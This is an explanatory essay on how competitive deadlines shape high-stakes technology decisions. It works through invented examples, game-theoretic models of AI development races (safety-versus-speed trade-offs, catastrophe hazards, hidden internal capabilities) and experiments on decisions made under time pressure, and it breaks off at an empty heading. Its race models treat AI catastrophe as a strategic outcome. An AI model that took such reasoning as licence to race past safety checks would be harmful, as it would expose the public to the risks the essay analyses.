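# How competitive time pressure affects high-stakes technology decisions

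## What a competitive deadline is and how it could harm a decision

Competitive time pressure is the pressure to decide sooner because somebody else may act first. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers, armies and AI companies all face it, often when a new technology appears to work and they must judge whether it works well enough to release. Suppose a company has finished a system for running power grids. It can release the system now or spend three more months looking for faults, but a rival is building something similar and may be close to release.

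*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks drawn from game theory, includes a fuller version of this choice. The chief machine-learning officer of a fictional firm, NovaMind, must decide whether to finish checking a product or rush its release. Regulators will probably standardize on whichever product gains early adoption. If NovaMind and its rival both finish their checks, they split the market and both products are safer. If only NovaMind finishes its checks, it loses nearly all the business and the officer takes the blame for excess caution. If only NovaMind rushes, it gets its best result, but everyone else faces more risk.

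A case like this can involve several kinds of hurry. Time pressure means having less time for one decision than the decider would otherwise take, as when the officer must answer by Friday but would have liked a month. Psychologists such as Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, distinguish time constraints, which are deadlines that people set themselves or receive from others, from the pressure that people perceive. Schedule pressure is pressure on a whole programme to meet promised dates, and it lasts for months or years. Software researchers often measure it as the share of a project's normal duration that managers have cut, so a twelve-month project cut to nine months has a schedule pressure of 25 percent.

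A competitive deadline is a date based on what the decider expects a rival to do, rather than on any requirement of the work itself. It can shorten the time available for a single decision or a whole programme. Deciders usually accept it for the sake of preemption, which means acting before the rival does.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

If the company releases at once and nothing goes wrong, it may still have decided badly. Decision quality means how well a choice used the evidence that the decider could have had at the time. Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, likewise says in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford professor Ron Howard shares honors pioneering decision analysis* that a decision can't be judged by its outcome.

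People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

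Much of the famous evidence about hurried technology decisions comes from disasters. Baron and Hershey observe that usually nobody sets up an inquiry into a decision that turned out well. They accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable first clue to a bad decision when an outsider doesn't know what the decider knew, and they give space-shuttle accidents as their example. The 1986 Challenger launch can be judged on better evidence than its outcome, because a record survives of what the engineers knew the night before.

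How much evidence should be gathered before a decision also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, wrote in a shareholder letter that irreversible decisions, which he called "one-way doors", should be made slowly and carefully, and reversible ones much faster (covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016)). In his letter a year later, reproduced in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he suggested making most decisions with around 70 percent of the information one would like to have. Many technology releases fall between the two types. A company can withdraw a web service in an afternoon, and it can patch grid software, but it cannot undo a blackout that the software has already caused.

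### What waiting is worth

Economists can explain precisely why an irreversible choice deserves more patience. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming before it knows how valuable the forest is. If the forest proves very valuable, leaving it standing is worth 320 in the chapter's units, compared with 140 for waiting and then clearing it. If it proves ordinary, clearing it after the wait is worth 140 and keeping it only 60. A government that waits can pick the better option in either case, but clearing the land today removes that choice. Waiting has this advantage only if the forest's value is uncertain, clearing is irreversible, and the government can learn more in the meantime.

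The grid company's choice has the same structure, with a rival added. The numbers that follow are invented, in millions of dollars. A sound system earns 100. There is a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault, and releasing a faulty system costs the company 300. Launching now is therefore worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

Three months of testing would catch a fault, if there is one, 80 percent of the time. If the test finds a fault, the company drops the system and earns nothing. The test never condemns a sound system. Each month of delay costs 2, so the whole test costs 6. With no rival about, testing first is worth

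0.9 × 100 − 0.02 × 300 − 6 = 78.

The 0.02 is the chance that a fault exists and the test misses it. Waiting gains the company 18.

Let q be the chance that the rival releases during those three months. Assume that the first to market takes everything, that launching today guarantees first place, and that the company pays for the full test even if it loses. Testing is then worth (1 − q) × 84 − 6, where 84 is the value of a tested launch before the cost of delay. This falls to 60, the value of launching now, when q reaches 18/84, or about 21 percent. Above that point, skipping the test is worth more to the company. The rival's chance of releasing reaches 21 percent over the three months if it is slightly less than 8 percent in each month.

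The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Launch now | Test first, no rival | Chance of being beaten above which the company skips the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 78 | 21% |
| The test catches only half of faults | 60 | 69 | 12% |
| A sound system still earns 40 in second place | 60 | 78 | 33% |
| A faulty release costs 600 | 30 | 72 | 54% |
| The chance of a fault is 2% | 92 | 90.8 | Skips it even with no rival |

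When its estimate of q rises from 20 to 23 percent, the company releases the product untested, although nothing about the system has changed. The product then has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, which testing would have reduced to about 2 percent.

The company's estimate of its rival therefore matters as much as its estimate of the fault. If the evidence supports a q of 10 percent, testing is worth 69.6 million dollars, and a company that convinces itself q is 30 percent and skips the test loses nearly 10 million dollars in expected value. That would be a bad decision even if the launch went perfectly. If the company has good grounds for 30 percent, skipping the test is a sound choice in its own interest.

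The company may test too little if it considers only its own losses. Suppose a faulty release does 600 of damage and the company pays for half, while other people bear the rest. If it had to count all the damage, it would test at any q up to 54 percent, but because it counts 300, it tests only up to 21 percent. Between those figures, skipping the test is sensible for the company but leaves other people worse protected. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a similar gap between private and public interests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Individual actors may accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique could then backfire by lowering the danger just enough to tempt a selfish actor to deploy.

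### Delay has costs too

The last row of the table shows that hurrying can be right even without a rival. If faults are rare, spending three months looking for them loses more than it gains. Delay can also cause harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, waiting for better science may avoid wasted spending, but warming and the harm from it continue to build up. For AI releases, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, include the opportunity cost of a late release in the decision, and point out that laboratories' existing safety frameworks address whether to deploy a model but don't model when.

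An early date alone does not prove that anyone decided badly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Since everyone alive will die anyway, and such a system might prevent it, he finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. Where the initial risk is low, he recommends launching as soon as possible unless safety research is advancing exceptionally fast, which might justify a couple of months' delay (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today, and notes that in some of Bostrom's cases the best choice is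 to launch immediately at a 95 percent chance of doom. They disagree about whose lives count, and neither argument depends on there being a rival.

### From a rival to a worse decision

The argument that competitive deadlines harm decisions rests on three claims: a rival sets the deadline, the deadline reduces deliberation, and less deliberation makes the decision worse. Deliberation here means gathering evidence, comparing options and hearing objections before committing. Each claim can be checked, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

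A rival set the deadline if the date would have moved had the rival disappeared. Often it would not have. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure in software usually seems to come from errors in cost estimation. Their account of the causes includes external business deadlines, managers who cannot defend a cautious estimate, and firms with no records of similar projects.

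Competition can also delay a decision. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) considers two firms deciding when to start research on the same patent. If the firms are identical and the first mover takes the whole prize, fear of preemption removes the value of waiting, so a firm invests as soon as it expects any profit. In the fuller model, where research takes an uncertain time to succeed, both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would, because the first to invest starts a race. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) also finds excessive delay, but in cases where the follower benefits from the pioneer's efforts, so each firm holds out in the hope of being second.

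An earlier date doesn't have to cut deliberation either. A company can drop features, hire testers or run its checks at the same time, and it has its own reasons to keep those checks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats competitive dynamics as a risk because racing makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, but it also includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the backlash that would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similarly careful position. Liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliability can all change what competition does, so its effects on evaluation and timing have to be established in each setting. For the grid company, that means finding out which test, review or objection it dropped.

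Less deliberation only sometimes leads to a worse decision. More time helps little if the available tests cannot detect the fault. Some people also work well under time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues mention the ground crew of Apollo 13 and a study in which professional accountants improved under pressure while students got worse. However, most of the high-quality software studies in their review report higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure, which is a poor trade for a product whose faults can hurt people.

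Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this argument. A formal model can show when a rival would lead a rational decision-maker to choose an earlier date, but its author has to assume how much the skipped checking was worth. Experiments on time pressure can assign time limits at random, so they can show that less time causes thinner deliberation and worse choices. Their weakness is the laboratory setting. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) notes that laboratory research often finds harm, while managers' decisions have attracted little interest. Racing experiments add a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), matched pairs chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, which can reveal whether the state of the race changes the choice but reveals little about how long anyone thought.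 Field data cover many decisions with real stakes, but firms in a hurry may differ from patient ones in other ways. Inquiries into accidents such as Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX can trace a deadline through meetings and memos to a particular check that somebody cut short, which makes them the best source on deliberation. However, they start from failures, so their findings need to be compared with fast programmes that went well. The records of AI laboratories and governments show what leaders believed about their rivals and sometimes how long testing lasted, but rarely what another three months of testing would have found.

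## What formal models of technology races predict

The grid company in the earlier example treated its rival's chance of releasing first as a fixed number. But the rival also has to decide how long to test, and its decision depends partly on what it expects the company to do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Economists have modelled patent races this way since around 1980. Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that harms everyone, including players who lost the race or never entered it.

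### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that most later modeling papers cite. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can overtake much better rivals by dropping its precautions when μ is small.

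In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. They call e enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The team runs the extra risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The two balance when

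s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The number of teams affects only the cost. With ten teams in the race, each expects to win one time in ten, so its own carelessness rarely comes back to hurt it.

More knowledge usually makes matters worse. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
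| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When every team knows where all the others stand, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. A team far ahead can take full precautions and still win, but one that is barely ahead has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

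There are exceptions to both patterns. When enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) are both low, a race in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can also reduce the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

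### More firms and fewer resources for each

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making AGI safe.

When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed overall, and AGI carries a higher risk of catastrophe when it arrives. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms put a larger share of their resources into speed as they try to outpace one another. Based on the arithmetic in Armstrong and colleagues, a further reason may be that a firm's own safety work matters to it mainly if it wins, which seldom happens in a crowded race.

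The model also has a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they still race. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so once others are racing it may as well try to win. This could explain why a chief executive would publicly warn about AI and keep building it, although other explanations would also fit.

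Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on catastrophe risk changes direction at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have more to devote to both speed and safety. A government that restricts computing power in a concentrated industry to reduce catastrophe risk could therefore increase it.

In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. The paper, which opens with the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942, finds that the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and that each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. Having a rival is dangerous in all of these models, but they differ on whether more rivals add to the danger, so merging laboratories is a less certain remedy than the first two models suggest.

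### When a shared disaster fails to deter

However terrible a disaster is, whether it makes everyone slow down depends on what each player expects the other to do.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

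In this example, winning is worth A = 100 and losing is worth B = 20. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by x = 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If accelerating also lowers a country's payoff by c = 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had held back.

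When c is 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating if its rival holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because if the rival accelerates, the country loses the 30 either way, and holding back only lowers its chance of winning. A higher c makes restraint possible here, but each country still has to believe that the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments.

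A repeated version of the model has many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that abandons restraint then has more to lose from years of mutual racing. That loss matters less as AGI gets closer, so restraint becomes harder to sustain.

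Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts with the race already under way. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10 and has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, the player who deployed first gets 60 and the other gets nothing. If it fails, each player loses 100. Deploying first is worth

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30,

while letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 100 = −50. A player who compares these two numbers deploys, even though it expects to lose 30.

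If a disaster costs 200 instead of 100, the numbers become −80 and −100. The difference is still 20, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whoever deploys. With the original numbers, a player deploys once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of disaster raises its upper limit to 220.

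Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, so his comparison leaves out the case in which neither player does. Both would get 0 in that case, which is better than −30. He also assumes that one player's waiting doesn't make the rival's AGI any safer. If waiting instead gave both sides time for more safety research, and the rival's AGI then had a 75 percent chance of working, waiting would be worth −25 and the player would prefer it to deploying first. Tan's result therefore fits a last-minute decision against a rival who is about to deploy much better than it fits the years before that.

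A player's incentive to deploy first is stronger if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's only 45 percent, a 100-point loss from disaster adds 5 points to its incentive to go first. The prize needed to trigger deployment then falls from 20 to 10. If the loss would be 200 points, it falls to zero. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the player's fear of disaster, and both players can have it at once, although they can't both be the safer one.

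### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust as they go. It examines when profit-seeking firms would choose pacing without government intervention. Pacing means advancing AI capability more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged this in September 2026.

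At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its speeds over time. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If a firm keeps racing, its capability will therefore eventually exceed the threshold.

There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it has not happened yet. This rate stays constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the firm's existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

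A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Consider two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, the whole future stream is worth

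1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. With a constant hazard rate λ, the stream is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

If r = 0.2, α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Racing is worth about 8.3 if the hazard λ is 0.02 and 5 if it is 0.1. The two are equal at λ = 0.05, and racing is worth more at any lower hazard. If these are annual rates, a hazard of 0.05 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Firms that care only about their profits would accept a risk just below that even if neither feared being beaten, because both prefer to race.

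This calculation compares two joint outcomes, both racing and both pacing. It isn't the full condition for an equilibrium, because neither firm can choose its rival's speed. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses more by slowing down than it would if both slowed. It gives up growth at the full rate α, and gets nothing back from restraint by the rival. Racing therefore remains stable up to a higher hazard, (1 − g)α, while pacing becomes possible at (1 − g)(α − β). Adding the values α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 to the example gives three regions:

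| Hazard rate | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

Between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh give a similar example, with different numbers, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down alone would lower its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make racing the better choice. In my example's units, racing can stay stable until the chance of disaster within ten years reaches 78 percent.

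Even in the regions where pacing is stable, it doesn't arise from every starting point. The leader has to wait for its rival to catch up before both can move along with the threshold. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader would lose so much growth and face so much danger while waiting that it prefers to race forever. Firms that have raced for a long time may therefore be unable to start pacing, even if they could have earlier.

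In this model, a higher hazard favours pacing because a leader that slows down lowers the danger and may persuade its rival to slow too. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. In Tan's model, a higher hazard does not favour pacing, because the player cannot change the chance of disaster by waiting.

### When progress is hidden

AI companies often use models internally that the public doesn't know about, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only on deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

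In the example above, with a hazard of 0.06, their formula implies that pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about eight months. With a hazard of 0.10, it holds for lags up to about four years. Above 0.15 it can hold with any lag, and below 0.05 it fails even with a very short one. They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research.

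In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals mostly raises the danger. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut precautions. Because teams choose a safety level only once, they can't later reward a rival for restraint or punish it for cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep making choices, so each can deter the other from speeding up by being ready to speed up too.

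Both effects could occur in a single race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would ease the pressure in the early years, because a leader who can see that its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Near the end, the laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and respond by deploying something unsafe.

### How much time a race might remove

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, they devote 50 percent, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they devote 0.06 percent, finish in 69 months and run a 6 percent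 risk.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also fixes the 50 percent research share in advance, then adjusts how much finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize until racing laboratories choose that share. In the fitted version, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore can't predict how fast laboratories will race. It calculates how much each possible cause contributes to an assumed speed, and how much slower laboratories would go under a common rule.

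Gan separates the causes by asking how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for receiving the payoff later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 again compensates for the later payoff, 0.5 arises because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and about 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. The contest's share is large mostly because of the assumed speed, which the other two causes are too weak to explain.

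The share of the catastrophe risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, because each makes the other worse. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If each laboratory must first take into account all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 percent, but no single percentage is the correct share for competition.

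Restraint by one laboratory reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk remains at 57 percent. In UChicago News, the economists behind the budgeting model are more hopeful that a convincing commitment by one firm would slow the others. Rivals slow down in both models, but Gan's figures suggest that they could slow down far too little. Gan also expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, because it sets no limit on speed and each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster.

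Full openness would work better in this model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the common rule sets. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### What the models take for granted

All these results assume a prize worth rushing for. If early arrival is half as decisive in Gan's model, the race takes 29 months instead of 18 and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. In a numerical example of Tan's model, promising the loser about 45.5 percent of the prize would raise the value that triggers deployment from 20 to 220, the level that is best for the two players together. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that followers might even do better than pioneers, which would change the incentives altogether. In Dai, Jiang and Wang's model of ordinary investment,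 for example, each firm waits for the other to go first. None of these models establishes whether AGI would bring a lasting lead, which is an empirical question.

In the models, the players also know the risks, or at least agree about them, but real decision-makers don't. Gan contrasts the 75 percent risk in his main scenario with AI researchers' median survey estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the model's results depend on the risk assumed. At a 25 percent risk, the common rule lowers the danger by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest's average share of the improvement drops from 65 to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, even the strongest contest can't produce the speed that Gan assumes.

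Delay must also improve safety to be worthwhile. In Gan's model, delay does this because safety research accumulates in the meantime. If the research did not accumulate, extra months would only prolong the laboratories' exposure to dangerous systems, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule. The same condition applied to the grid company's three months of testing.

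Finally, the models assume that players make no mistakes. A team that cuts its precautions knows what it is giving up and has correctly worked out that the cut serves its interests. A race can therefore end in disaster even when every team reasons correctly about its own interests. The models explain why a rival can be a reason to hurry, but they don't cover people who overlook evidence because they are in a hurry or who misjudge how close a rival is.

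Such a misjudgment could still start a race. Suppose two firms are pacing at a hazard level where both racing and pacing are stable, and one wrongly concludes that the other has begun to race. Its best response is to race as well. Once the other firm notices, it has a sound reason to do the same.

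## What experiments show about deciding against the clock

The formal models leave out the mistakes people make in a hurry. To identify these mistakes, psychologists and economists randomly assign some people a strict time limit and let others take as long as they like.

### Trading accuracy for speed

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* notes that monkeys, rodents and even insects make the same trade. The most common explanation is the drift-diffusion model. For example, a person might watch a cloud of moving dots and have to say whether the dots are drifting left or right. In the model, the viewer receives very noisy evidence that points to the correct answer on average, keeps a running total of it, and answers when the total reaches a threshold in either direction.

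Let a be the threshold, v the drift (how fast evidence for the correct answer builds up on average) and s the noise. If the total starts midway between the two answers, the formulas in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* come to

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. Setting v = s = 1 gives these results:

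| Threshold | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.2% |

Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean time by about 70 percent and raises the error rate from 12 to 27 percent. Someone who starts at a threshold of 3 can save a third of the time while adding fewer than two errors per hundred decisions. The harm from a deadline therefore depends on how much evidence the person would have gathered without it.

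The best time to spend on a decision also depends on how good the evidence is. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes the best policy for someone trying to answer as many questions correctly as possible in a fixed period. When the evidence is very clear, the person needs only a little of it. When it is worthless, they should guess at once. With a pause of 2 time units between questions and s = 1, the formulas above give a best average time per question of about 0.01 when v is 0.1, 0.38 when v is 1, and 0.18 when v is 3. Long deliberation is most useful when the evidence is informative but noisy, as it often is in safety testing, where a few odd results may mean a serious fault or nothing at all. A mistake in this task means only one missed point, so releasing a dangerous technology calls for more caution than this policy.

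In the model so far, people stop when they have seen enough evidence, which takes less time when the evidence is clear than when it is mixed. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) also describes a version in which people must answer at a fixed time with whatever evidence they have. If that time is 0.76, the mean decision time for a threshold of 1, they make errors 19 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. A competitive deadline is closer to this version, because a confusing test result doesn't change the rival's date.

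*Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects* reports patterns that the model cannot explain if hurrying changes only the threshold. People may be able to escape the trade-off for a while. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* proposes that a high reward makes extra effort worthwhile, and that this effort reduces noise, so people become both faster and more accurate.

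### How people save time

Most practical decisions involve comparing several options on several qualities. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a computer to simulate ten ways of doing this. In the most thorough one, the decider multiplies each option's score on every quality by that quality's importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. A simpler rule ignores importance and adds up the raw scores. Another, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important quality and discards every option below a cutoff, then repeats this with the next quality until one option remains. The lexicographic rule, simpler still, picks the option that is best on the most important quality and ignores the other qualities.

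No simple rule did well on every kind of problem, but under time limits several were clearly more accurate than full weighing. Payne and colleagues had expected this, because a simple rule is usually further along when time runs out. Suppose an engineer must choose among four designs that differ on four qualities. Full weighing requires 16 scores and 16 multiplications. If time runs out halfway, the engineer has totals for two designs and knows nothing about the other two, so the best design has only an even chance of being among those considered. In less time, the engineer could have compared all four designs on the most important quality.

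Payne and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they recorded what information people looked at. People adapted well to time pressure, and their methods matched the efficient ones from the simulation to a significant degree. Switching to a simpler rule may therefore be the best use of the time left, even if more time would have been better.

People adapt less well when their aims conflict. In the experiments in *When time is money*, delay reduced the payoff, and people who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than people who aimed to save effort.

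Stress can shorten deliberation even without a deadline. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit, some under stress and some not. The stressed students more often answered before they had considered all the options, and they went through them less systematically. It made no difference whether they could control the source of the stress. If stress about a rival works the same way, a company could give its reviewers an extra week and still get a hasty review.

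Experienced managers report similar habits. For *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, John Maule and Barbara Summers asked 220 managers about a recent decision under time pressure, such as whom to hire or how much to bid for a job. The managers rated how much they had used each of 37 ways of coping, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). Their answers fell into six groups:

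| Way of coping | Average use |
|---|---|
| Working longer | 3.2 |
| Concentrating on the most important information | 3.1 |
| Relying on intuition | 3.0 |
| Working faster | 2.7 |
| Involving other people | 2.7 |
| Ignoring or renegotiating the deadline | 1.8 |

Participants in laboratory experiments can't work late or ask a colleague for help, so those experiments may overstate the harm that a deadline does in a company. The managers also tended to combine ways of coping with a deadline, while people in an earlier laboratory study tended either to speed up or to concentrate on the important information. Managers who relied more on intuition tended to say that their decision had suffered. But they were judging their own decisions from memory, and they couldn't have reported missing evidence that they never noticed.

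The managers rarely questioned the deadline, and Maule and Summers could not tell whether the managers were unwilling or unable to do so. When a deadline comes from competition, nobody can grant an extension.

### What happens if nobody objects

A default is the option that takes effect unless somebody chooses otherwise. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested whether people are more likely to accept the default when they are in a hurry. Participants earned an extra 10 cents and then decided whether to give it to a charity. The default was to donate for half of them and to keep the money for the other half.

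In an experiment with 119 people, White and colleagues gave some participants two seconds to decide whether to make an imaginary donation. Of these, 73 percent donated when donating was the default and 31 percent when it was not. Among people with unlimited time, the figures were 50 and 57 percent, not a significant difference. In pooled data from all their studies, which included 2,359 people, the default shifted donations by 45 percentage points when time was short and by 10 when it was not.

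The default influenced donations most when the deadline was a surprise. In an experiment with 637 Americans, it shifted donations by 46 points among people who knew they had two seconds to decide, and by 65 points among people who didn't know. White and colleagues suspect that people who know about the limit notice the default's influence and try to correct for it.

Two seconds is barely enough time to read the options and click, so some participants may have accepted the default because they had no time to change it. Two pilot studies with longer limits found no significant effect. Earlier experiments by other researchers, in which people took between 20 seconds and five minutes, also found no link between decision time and accepting the default. A board with three weeks to decide has enough time to choose an option other than the default.

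A board can still run out of time to settle an argument, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. An unfinished investigation ends in a release if the product ships unless somebody proves it unsafe, but in a delay if somebody must first show that it is safe. Time pressure could therefore lead two companies with the same engineers and evidence to make opposite mistakes.

### Does hurry make people take risks?

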